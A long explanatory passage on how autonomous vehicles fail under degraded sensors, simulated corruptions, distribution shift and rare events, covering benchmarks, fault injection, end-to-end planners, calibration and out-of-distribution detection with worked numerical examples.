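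## Experiments with degraded and faulty sensors

Many experiments resemble the mud test, but most simulate the fault in software. Researchers corrupt a sensor signal in a known way, then measure how many objects the perception software misses or how the vehicle drives. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the causes of bad readings into five groups: damaged hardware, the environment, poor calibration, software errors inside the sensor, and combinations of these. They also released a toolkit that simulates 94 such faults in cameras, lidar and radar.

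### How each sensor fails

A camera pixel measures brightness by collecting light for a fraction of a second. Low sun can saturate the pixel, which then gives the same reading whatever is in front of it, and no later processing of that image can recover the lost detail. In darkness, random variation makes up a larger share of the reading. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1 per cent from one image to the next, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10 per cent. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the image, because a van at 15 m/s moves half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft dark patch that can cover a whole pedestrian. The American investigation of Tesla's low-visibility crashes also covers glare and airborne dust.

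Lidar times how long a laser pulse takes to return. Fog droplets, smoke and dust scatter the pulse in both directions, so distant objects fade first. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) models the chance that a point at distance *d* is still detected as e^(−αd), where α depends on how thick the fog is. If half the points are detected at 20 metres, a quarter are detected at 40 and an eighth at 60. The particles also reflect light back to the sensor, so a dense plume of smoke can look like a wall. Still water returns few pulses to a vehicle, but under a bridge some could bounce off the water to the underside of the bridge and return the same way. The lidar would then plot a surface far below the road, as if the vehicle were approaching a pit.

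Radar works through fog because its waves, about four millimetres long, are far larger than the droplets. However, the waves reflect strongly from metal and concrete, such as the walls on both sides of an underpass. An echo that returns by way of a wall travels further than a direct one, so the radar shows a "ghost" vehicle behind the wall. Possenti and colleagues add that water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal, so a radar that works in rain may still be impaired by a wet film on its cover. Gadd also lists speckle (random bright spots) and ringing (false echoes around a strong one).

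A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. Tall buildings may block the direct signal while a reflection still gets through. If the reflection travels an extra 30 metres, it arrives 100 billionths of a second late and the satellite seems 30 metres further away. The signals are also so weak at ground level that a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. Such jamming usually leaves the vehicle without a position, which its software can detect. Spoofing, in which somebody transmits counterfeit satellite signals, is worse because the receiver may report a plausible but wrong position.

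When a vehicle loses satellite signals, it can estimate its movement from its wheel and inertial sensors. Wheel sensors count turns, so if the wheels turn far enough to cover 20 metres but slip for a fifth of that, the software records 20 metres when the vehicle has moved 16. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up acceleration over time to get speed, and speed to get position. A small constant error *b* in acceleration therefore grows into a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.01 m/s², the estimated position is off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

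Gadd reports that motion estimates from radar improve if the software assumes that a vehicle can't move sideways, because this exposes false matches between one scan and the next. The assumption holds on a dry road but presumably not in a skid. A van in a flooded underpass, for example, could lose its satellite signal and have to rely more on radar just as its wheels start to slip.

### Calibration and timing errors

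Two working sensors can still give conflicting positions for the same object if the software has the wrong figures for where they point. Calibration measures each sensor's position, angle and optical properties, but vibration or heat can make those measurements out of date. If a camera turns by one degree after calibration, the software misplaces an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, which is enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane.

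End-to-end networks depend on camera position too. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) cites a simulator study by Stelzer and colleagues in which networks drove worse when the sensor arrangement differed from the one in training. Training on several arrangements reduced the problem.

Timing errors also cause a vehicle's software to misplace objects. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) approximates the position error as speed times delay. At 15 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay misplaces a stationary object by 1.5 metres. If the vehicle is turning at 20 degrees per second, the same delay adds an angular error of two degrees, which is about a metre at a distance of 30 metres. When the camera data is on time and the lidar data is late, the software may place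 one cyclist in two positions and have to determine whether there are two cyclists.

*SWIFT* (2026) tested delay in a closed loop, where the vehicle's movements determine what its sensors record next. The test used Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes with a driving score out of 100, and the vehicle kept following its old steering, throttle and brake commands until new ones took effect. The score fell from 50.24 with a 500-millisecond delay to 11.32 with a one-second delay, and the system succeeded on fewer than 1 per cent of routes at the longer delay. The system also made fewer decisions at that delay, only one per second, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from old images and how much from infrequent decisions.

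### Corruption benchmarks

The best-known tests that use corrupted driving data are KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Robo3D, all released in 2023. Each uses recordings of real drives that have been altered by computer. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), which still uses KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, describes 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data at five levels of severity. Robo3D covers lidar only. The usual metric is mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and gives fewer false alarms.

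Detectors now do fairly well on these tests. *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines camera and lidar, scores 74.9 on clean nuScenes data and averages 68.5 over 20 corruptions, a relative loss of about 8.5 per cent. It keeps at least 99 per cent of its score when the lidar loses points or picks up pulses from another lidar, but snow is a reported weakness.

A detector that relies on a camera alone can lose far more accuracy. In *VALISENS* (2025), a camera-based detector's mAP fell from 65 to 54 and then to 28 as the camera's condition worsened. *VALISENS* used different data and corruptions from MambaFusion, so the gap between the two results does not measure how much the lidar helped.

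Combining sensors helps if the software can rely on whichever one still works. Many systems convert camera and lidar data into two bird's-eye maps of the road and merge them. Training only on healthy sensors does not teach a network to ignore a faulty map, so bad data from a blinded camera can contaminate good lidar data. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that this common design suffers "substantial performance deterioration" when either sensor's data is missing, corrupted or noisy. The paper adds a module to handle such cases and reports large improvements on MultiCorrupt, a newer collection of camera and lidar corruptions. MambaFusion also uses a simpler precaution, withholding a sensor at random during training with a probability of 15 per cent.

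Neither remedy guarantees much when both sensors fail together, the common-cause failure that undermined the van's two water detectors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds snow, fog and motion blur to camera and lidar data at the same severity. The paper overstates the novelty of this test by saying that existing methods corrupt only one sensor at a time. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) had already tested 13 combinations of camera and lidar corruption, some of which affected both sensors. Equal severity is also an arbitrary choice, because fog that ruins a camera image may leave a lidar with much of its range, and a splash of mud may cover one sensor completely and miss the other.

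### Fault injection

A lower detection score does not show whether a vehicle would crash. A detector might miss ten parked cars on the far side of the road without consequence, but missing one pedestrian ahead could cause a collision. Engineers can study the effects of errors on driving through fault injection, in which they insert errors into a running system, such as a wrong distance or a corrupted throttle command, and track how the vehicle's movement changes.

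Choosing which errors to insert is difficult. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) lists 98,400 possible faults for two driving systems, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. None of the 5,000 random injections tried over several weeks produced a safety hazard. The systems recalculated their decisions many times a second, so a brief error usually disappeared before it affected the vehicle. Filters smoothed out other errors, and in most scenes there was nothing close enough to hit.

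Their tool, DriveFI, looks for moments when an error would matter. It calculates a safety margin:

δ = distance the vehicle can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

A fault is critical if it lowers δ from above zero to zero or below. To find such faults quickly, DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each link has a probability. The links follow the flow of data through the driving system, from the world model to the steering and throttle. The researchers first record a run without faults. The software then sets one variable in the network to a wrong value, estimates the vehicle's next speed and position, and recalculates δ. The simulator runs only the faults that the network predicts to be critical.

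In one example, a vehicle is travelling at 33.5 m/s on a motorway when another car changes lanes and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. If a fault makes the throttle command jump from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, even full braking comes too late. If the same fault had occurred a few seconds earlier, the vehicle would probably have recovered.

DriveFI found 561 critical faults in less than four hours, and 460 of them became hazards in simulation. Those 460 came from only 68 of 7,200 scenes, which helps explain why random testing found nothing. The result is good evidence that a vehicle isn't necessarily safe just because thousands of random faults caused no harm. It doesn't show how often critical faults occur on the road, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme values, and nobody knows how many dangerous faults the Bayesian network missed.

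DriveFI could corrupt a variable such as "distance to obstacle" because the Nvidia and Baidu systems had one. A pure end-to-end network may have no such variable, in which case engineers have to inject errors before or after the network, or into the computer that runs it. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that injects such errors using real computing hardware. It delays the timestamps on sensor data, shifts the recorded positions and angles of sensors, and flips individual bits in the processors. If a delay exceeds what the perception model can tolerate, the rig treats the image as lost.

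### End-to-end driving systems

The 2025 paper *Bridging Past and Future* replaced an end-to-end planner's camera views with blank images in a test on the nuScenes dataset. The planner's average path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, and its collision rate from 0.09 to 1.83 per cent. That collision rate is surprisingly low for a planner with no view of the road, probably because the test compares a planned path with a recorded drive and never lets the planner's mistakes build up. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, note that path error on nuScenes depends mostly on the vehicle's own motion. A planner can therefore score well by roughly continuing its current motion.

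*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) also found that path error can be misleading. With corrupted camera and lidar data, the established planners UniAD and VAD stayed close to the recorded path but scored poorly on collisions.

Guo and Song therefore selected 691 of 5,043 moments in nuScenes, each with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist on or near the path that the human driver took. They placed simulated dirt or glare either over this hazard or at the same height on the other side of the image. The main planner, AutoVLA, is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a driving instruction and produces a path. The table gives the share of its five-second plans that overlapped a hazard, for 688 of these moments.

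| Condition of the camera images | Plans that collide |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Same dirt elsewhere in the image | 16.9% |
| Strong glare over the hazard, all four input images | 20.9% |
| Same glare, latest image only | 16.6% |
| Fog | 20.2% |
| Rain | 16.6% |

The dirt covered about a third of the image in both positions, but it made a clear difference only when it hid the hazard. When dirt hid a pedestrian, AutoVLA planned much as if the road were empty instead of more cautiously. Of the 39 plans that collided only when dirt covered the hazard, 36 went further than the clean plan. The average increase across all 39 was 5.4 metres.

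Another planner, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when dirt covered the hazard, and its collision rate barely changed in the main test. On real night recordings, however, its collision rate was nine percentage points higher with dirt over the hazard than with dirt elsewhere, even though it still planned a slightly shorter distance. Simulated fog raised its collision rate by 8.7 points in the main set of scenes but had no significant effect in a held-out set, so the fog result is less certain.

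The collision rates do not measure how often a vehicle would crash on the road. AutoVLA's plan collides in 16 per cent of clean scenes partly because the test scores a single five-second plan, while a moving vehicle would keep replanning.

In the glare tests, three earlier clean images prevented most of the harm, which suggests a possible repair. Guo and Song's software replaces a dirty region, or the whole image if more than a quarter is bad, with the last clean view. This lowered AutoVLA's collision rate under dirt from 21.0 to 16.0 per cent. However, the replacement image was two seconds old, and the median speed in the 691 scenes was only 1.9 m/s. A vehicle at that speed travels less than four metres in two seconds, but at 15 m/s it would travel 30 metres, and the old image would not show a pedestrian who had stepped out in the meantime.

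Planning performance may also drop abruptly as image quality declines. In one scene from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), increasing blur lowers a comparison planner's score from 94.42 to 86.37 out of 100, and one more step of blur moves its planned path off the drivable area. The researchers selected the scene because it showed a steep drop, so it shows that such drops can happen but not how common they are.

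Lambertenghi and colleagues tested corruptions on a moving car, which few others have done. They fed altered data to a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a city street with parked cars. They tested two driving systems, a network that turned camera images into steering and a system that used lidar to detect obstacles and plan around them. Before each road test, they measured the same corruption's effect on recorded data.

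| Corruption | Effect on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera image | Mean squared steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Filter that keeps fine detail and removes broad shading | Mean squared steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
| Random loss of lidar points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest severity |
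| Isolated false lidar readings | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three severities |

Results on the recordings poorly predicted what happened on the road. For lidar, the researchers suspect that flickering detections explain the mismatch. Parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections and reappeared, so the planner kept changing its path, although the average detection rate hardly fell. The 119 runs were spread over dozens of corruptions, with about one run for most settings, so some individual results may be luck. The overall mismatch is harder to attribute to luck because it appeared in both driving systems and in both directions.

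### Sensor health monitoring

If AutoVLA had detected that a third of its image was missing, it could have slowed down. A vehicle can check its sensors by confirming that data arrives on time, looking for impossible values, comparing one sensor with another, and testing whether an image is sharp enough to use.

*AlphaTruck* (2026) describes an off-road robot truck whose software checks for corrupted data and low update rates. The team also compares the truck's estimated path with a high-precision satellite position. Monitoring can also cause failures. When the team recorded every data stream at once, the load on the computers caused sensor drivers, the programs that read the sensors, to fail.

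A sensor that stops working completely is easy to detect. If a camera should deliver 30 images a second and delivers none, a timer can detect the failure within a fraction of a second. A camera that is slowly getting dirtier still delivers 30 images a second in the right format, and each looks almost exactly like the one before. If a lidar lost 0.5 per cent of its remaining range every week, the weekly change would not stand out from normal variation, but after a year the lidar would have lost 23 per cent of its range.

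A detector's confidence scores may not reveal that a camera is degraded. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, points out that a detector can remain highly confident when its images are poor. When the detector misses an object, it produces no output for that object, and so no low-confidence warning.

The repair software from Guo and Song flags a textured part of the image when its detail falls below 35 per cent of the detail in a reference image. On a real vehicle, the software could update that reference after every image that passes. Mud that thickened slowly enough would then become part of the reference, and the software would never flag it. A fixed reference, such as an image of a known sign at the depot, would avoid this, but the software would have to distinguish dirt from a change in weather or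 light.

Other sensors can also serve as a reference, but when the camera and lidar disagree, the disagreement isn't enough to show which is wrong. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnosis system that assumes the radar has no faults and uses it to check the camera and lidar, which works only as long as the assumption is true. They also warn that combining sensors can mask a fault, because the merged result may stay good while one sensor deteriorates. The vehicle then loses its backup without any visible sign.

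Aher's monitor judges a single image. A network estimates the severity of 12 problems, including fog, blur and a blocked lens, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula then combines these into a health score:

health = (1 − severity₁)^w₁ × (1 − severity₂)^w₂ × …

The exponent *w* is larger for more dangerous problems. A blocked lens has an exponent of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives a score of 0.7^1.84, or about 0.52. Aher classes anything below 0.6 as critical. Darkening at the edges of the image has an exponent of 0.77, so the same severity gives 0.76, which counts only as degraded. Because the parts are multiplied, one serious problem can make the total score low even when the other eleven readings are good, whereas an average could mask it.

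As Aher increased the severity of each problem, the health score usually gave a warning before a standard object detector failed, with an average lead of 0.47 on the severity scale. Because this lead is measured in severity rather than time, it is useful when dirt builds up over an hour but may not be when a lorry throws mud over the whole lens at once. Aher trained the monitor entirely on simulated problems, but it also worked on real images of fog, rain and snow.

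It is not clear how common slow optical decline is. The VALISENS project repeatedly heated and cooled cameras to imitate ageing and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so its monitor mainly checks for dirt, ice, weather and defective pixels. That test covered only cameras and one kind of stress. Possenti and colleagues report that ageing laser diodes reduce a lidar's range.

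### What simulated corruption leaves out

Almost all these results depend on simulated conditions, and different simulations of the same weather give different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied three fog models to identical lidar recordings. On average, the detector kept 77 per cent of its detections under one model, 88 per cent under another and 95 per cent under the third. With four snow models, the figure ranged from 35 to 96 per cent. A developer could therefore make a vehicle look fragile or robust in snow by choosing the snow model. Some of the more detailed weather models were also far too slow for the road tests. The slowest took about 35 seconds on average to alter one lidar scan.

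*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested many networks that label each part of a street image, first on images with simulated effects and then on photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness. Across all conditions, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for a brightness change compared with real night. Simulated snow is therefore a reasonable way to rank these networks for real snow, but simulated fog of this type is a poor guide to which will do best in real fog. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the simulated effects lowered the scores by the right amount.

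The problem may be worse in a fully simulated world. *DispBench* (2025), a study of software that estimates distance from pairs of images, found that the effect of corruptions on computer-generated scenes did not predict their effect on real photographs. This is a reason for caution about closed-loop results from simulators, but the comparison on real photographs covered only two networks, too few to support the paper's conclusion that driving simulators are unsuitable for such tests.

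Most simulations of bad conditions change one thing at a time. Real rain puts drops on the lens, makes the road reflective, weakens lidar returns and lengthens braking distances, all at once. A camera reacts to real glare by shortening its exposure, which darkens the rest of the scene, but software that adds glare to a finished image may not reproduce this darkening. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets concentrate on bad weather and contain few examples of internal damage, calibration errors or several faults together.

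Simulated corruption can still be useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their steering network on altered images, then drove it with real mud on the windscreen, in rain and in low sun, with three runs in each condition. The retrained network coped better overall than the original and drove just as well in normal conditions. The network used only a camera, so the test did not measure how often the same mud would also blind a lidar.

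## Experiments on models and data in unfamiliar conditions

A van with clean, working sensors can still misjudge a scene unlike those in its training data. Its camera may capture a sharp image of a street full of wildfire smoke, but the perception software may fail to detect the people in it. Such model errors are more likely under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data.

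### New appearances, new frequencies and changed meanings

Let *x* be what the sensors record and *y* the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "stop". Each pair has some probability P(x, y) in the training data, and distribution shift means that this probability is different on the road. It is the product of two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x | y) describes what things look like. Smoke changes it by turning a pedestrian's normally sharp outline into a grey smudge. P(y) describes how often things occur. It changes when people evacuate a town on foot along a motorway, where they look much as they always do but are far more common than in the training data.

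When a shape is hard to identify, a model relies on how common each type of object was in its training data. Suppose that on an ordinary motorway one detected shape in 10,000 is a pedestrian, and that a pedestrian is 50 times more likely than anything else to appear as a blurred upright shape. The chance that such a blur is a pedestrian is then about 0.5 per cent, so a model can reasonably ignore it. During the evacuation, when one shape in ten is a pedestrian, the chance is about 85 per cent. A model that learned the ordinary frequencies would still estimate it at 0.5 per cent.

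The rule that connects a scene to the right action can also change. A green light normally means go, but not when a police officer directing traffic is holding that lane back. If the officer is in view, a model could in principle learn the exception, because the image differs from that of an ordinary green light. But if a lorry hides the officer, the image may match thousands in which driving on was correct, in which case better vision would not help.

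Within an hour, a wildfire near a town can produce smoke that hides cars and people, send evacuees walking onto the motorway, and lead officers to wave traffic through red lights. Training data may include each of these conditions but not the combination. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *OT-Drive*. Training covers a small part of the possible combinations of weather, time of day and road type, and the vehicle then meets one outside that part. Six kinds of weather, four times of day and ten kinds of road make 240 combinations. Including the presence or absence of crowds and of police raises the number to 960.

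### Faults in training data and maps

Some model errors occur when a vehicle encounters a type of object missing from the training data. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) replaced pedestrians with animals in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Two of the models tested were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, but often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles.

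Labels can also be wrong. People draw a box around each object in a training image and name it, and if they miss a pedestrian, the network learns to treat that pedestrian as background. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several widely used datasets relabelled, with at least 11 people judging each object. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the number of labelled objects rose by 60 per cent, from 39,597 to 63,348. This overstates the problem, because many of the added objects were tiny or lay in areas that KITTI's creators had deliberately left out. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators, missing labels amounted to 2.4 per cent of the original total, badly placed boxes to 5.5 per cent and wrong classes to 1.2 per cent.

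Label errors are difficult to find automatically. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a partly automated method that left up to 66 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian label errors undetected. Careless correction could also add more errors than it removed.

Maps go out of date, and a model can depend on them too heavily. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combines an ordinary navigation map with live sensor data to draw a detailed map of the road. When the researchers deleted more than 70 per cent of the lines in the navigation map, the model did worse than it did with no map. It sometimes left out parts of the road that its sensors could detect, because the navigation map did not show them. Randomly deleting 10 per cent of the lines during training made the model less sensitive to gaps. After a landslide, the van's map may instead show a road that is no longer there.

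Map labels used for training can also be faulty. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) explains that if a recording vehicle's estimated position is wrong, the map labels no longer line up with its camera images. An error in the vehicle's estimated angle displaces distant features most.

Even so, a map that matches the ground is valuable. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) planned routes for an off-road robot from satellite images, aerial lidar and other map data. On seven routes, operators had to intervene about 85 per cent less often than when the robot planned from its own sensors alone. The benefit would presumably shrink if a flood had changed the terrain since the map data were collected.

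Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, built a benchmark of 180,000 scenes to measure this in driving models. They argue that training a general vision-language model on driving data erodes the broad knowledge that made it attractive for handling rare events. *RECALL* (2026) demonstrates the effect in robots that handle objects. When the researchers retrained a model only on new examples of recovering from mistakes, its overall success rate fell far below its starting level. Mixing in the old data prevented this, and the model still succeeded in 95.6 per cent of attempts at the tasks it had not practised again. An engineer who trains the van on floods would therefore need to keep dry roads in the training data and then test the van on them again.

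### Driving tests with rare events

Ordinary driving provides few rare events to learn from. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs for difficult situations, including flooded roads, roadside fires and uniformed people directing traffic. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, software selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of all the driving. The published dataset contains 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras.

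Models taking the test have to plan the next five seconds from a critical moment. Human raters have already scored three possible paths for that moment from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 11 m/s or more, "close enough" means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthways after three seconds. Beyond that, the score falls steeply:

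score = rating × 0.1^(deviation ÷ tolerance − 1)

A path 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 would score 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. No path can score below 4.

Six entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best used a large vision-language model, but a small network with only three front cameras came within 0.45 points of it. These averages are hard to interpret as evidence of safety because the minimum score is 4. A model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and 4 in the rest, where it drove into the hazard, would average 8, higher than all six.

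In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models, in simulations of complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. One version collided in 58.8 per cent of the simulations and another in 61.1 per cent. After further training on 10,000 randomly chosen driving examples, the first version's collision rate fell to 11.1 per cent. With rare events added to the training data, it fell to zero.

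The percentages imply that there were only about 18 test scenes, so the rare-event data prevented about two collisions. Most of the improvement came from the random examples, which suggests that much of the original failure had little to do with rarity.

*Fail2Drive* isolates the effect of unfamiliarity more carefully. It uses 100 pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has an unfamiliar feature. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. The table shows the four strongest models' scores, which combine driving quality and success.

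| What was unfamiliar | Example | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant to the route | Construction in the next lane | Minor |
| The look of something to slow down for | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| The look or layout of something to steer around | A work zone without its warning sign | 33.6% |
| The behaviour required | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |

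Better perception would not have prevented some of these failures. The planner PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, but its score at a construction site fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed. SimLingo, a vision-language model, collided in 87 per cent of the runs in which pedestrians walked along its lane. Its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

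A rule-based program succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them could be driven. However, the simulator gave it perfect information, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover these situations. CARLA's scenes are only roughly realistic, so the falls in performance may be larger or smaller on real roads.

Off-road vehicles have to recognise unfamiliar ground as well as unfamiliar objects. Zhao and colleagues tested four programs that mark the drivable part of an image. Each program's score is the area that both it and a human marked, divided by the area that either marked. On one dataset, an older program's score fell from 92.3 per cent in familiar combinations of conditions to 68.4 per cent in unfamiliar ones, while OT-Drive's fell only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. OT-Drive estimates the weather, time of day and road type separately, which lets it recombine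 what it has learned about each.

This result depends on two unfamiliar scenes. On a second dataset, which has four unfamiliar scenes, the older program lost only 2.5 points, while a program that had done fairly well on the first dataset lost 7.9. OT-Drive lost about one point, so its advantage is more consistent. But it chooses from a fixed list of conditions, and the tests don't show how it would handle a condition missing from that list.

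### Recorded and interactive tests

Like the nuScenes tests of end-to-end planners, WOD-E2E scores plans made from moments in a recorded drive, so a model's mistakes never build up.

A simplified calculation shows how much errors can compound when a model is steering. Suppose the model makes ten decisions a second, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. On a ten-second recording, it makes 100 decisions and an average of 0.1 errors. Now suppose the model is steering, and its first error takes the vehicle somewhere unfamiliar, where every later decision is also wrong. The expected number of errors is then about 0.001 × 100² ÷ 2, or 5, which is 50 times as many. Real vehicles often recover, so this is close to a worst case.

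In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well four leading end-to-end models turn at junctions. The models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully on recorded moments. When they steered through realistic simulations built from real drives, they passed only 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent. Only about a tenth of failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

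Small errors in direction explained many of the failures. A vehicle that is four degrees off course drifts about 1.4 metres sideways over 20 metres. Gao and colleagues selected turns that three models normally passed and rotated the vehicle by four degrees at the entrance. Rotating it in the more harmful direction made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. Moving the vehicle five centimetres sideways had almost no effect. The researchers also corrected the heading in 71 turns that models had failed, usually by less than two degrees, and the models then passed 36 of them. With corrections of the same size in a random direction, they passed three.

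Some scores from recorded drives predict performance in interactive tests better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from both kinds of test. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not reliably predict interactive driving scores (the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean smaller errors always went with better driving). A score from NAVSIM, which checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with interactive driving scores across eight models.

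NAVSIM is therefore useful for separating weak models from strong ones, although eight models is a small sample. It is less useful for comparing the best ones. The four models in the turning test scored within about three points of each other on NAVSIM, but their driving results differed widely. A model's rank can also change for reasons other than safety. One cautious model came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the interactive test, which penalises slow driving.

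Training for longer on recordings can make a model drive worse. In *Lao Siji* (2026), longer training produced the smallest path error among a group of related models, but also added the most at-fault failures when the model drove.

Interactive tests can also miss weaknesses. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner without cameras that scored 32.2 per cent in one of the simulators used for the turning test, compared with 36.4 per cent for a camera-based counterpart. Because the planner did nearly as well without cameras, the simulator is a poor test of perception.

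### Confidence and calibration

A vehicle could slow down or request help in an unfamiliar scene if its software reliably estimated its own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its predictions are correct as often as its confidence scores imply. For example, 93 per cent of the objects it labels "pedestrian" with 93 per cent confidence should be pedestrians. Engineers check this by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

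A model's average calibration can hide poor calibration in rare conditions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 90 per cent confidence, 990 of them in clear air and 10 in smoke. If it is right 91 per cent of the time in clear air and 40 per cent in smoke, its overall accuracy is about 90.5 per cent, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. In smoke, however, its confidence is more than twice its accuracy.

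Training labels can encourage overconfidence in object detectors. A standard label assigns an object to one class with complete certainty, even if four of eleven people would have chosen another. Penquitt and colleagues instead recorded the share of people who chose each class. They found that current detectors' confidence did not match human judgements of which objects were ambiguous.

Predicting when the whole system will need help is also difficult. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, estimates the probability that its driver is about to take over. *BATON* (2026) compared these estimates with what drivers did. On a scale where random guessing would score about 0.12 and perfect prediction would score 1, openpilot scored 0.29 and a simple model trained by the researchers scored 0.77. The comparison covered only 26 routes. When limited to one false alarm an hour, the best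 of the researchers' models caught 28 per cent of takeovers.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can add a detector that measures how closely a scene resembles the training data, instead of relying on the model's confidence. Some detectors compare the network's internal representation of a scene with its representations of training scenes. Others compare the software's predictions with what happens next. If the software repeatedly mispredicts where nearby cars will go, conditions have probably changed.

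*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this second approach as a search for a change point, the moment when prediction errors start to follow a different pattern. One bad prediction could be chance, so the detector needs more evidence before it raises an alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but delays real ones, so the van may reach the water before the alarm is raised.

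Even a detector that sounds accurate can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. Of 100,000 scenes, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 familiar scenes, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

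95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 0.019, or about 2 per cent

Familiar scenes are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more alarms than unfamiliar scenes do, which is known as the base-rate problem. If each of Waymo's 3,000 cars encountered one scene a minute, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would raise about 9,000 false alarms an hour. The 70 remote staff on duty would each have to answer almost 130 an hour.

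Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few unfamiliar scenes. The table compares the example with a hypothetical improvement and two settings of a real detector from *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026). The last column assumes that 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar.

| Detector | Unfamiliar scenes caught | Familiar scenes flagged | Alarms that are right |
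|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Same, with fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Real detector, sensitive setting | 52.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Real detector, strict setting | 23.4% | 1% | 2.3% |

At its strict setting, the real detector misses more than three-quarters of the anomalies, and nearly all its alarms would still be false.

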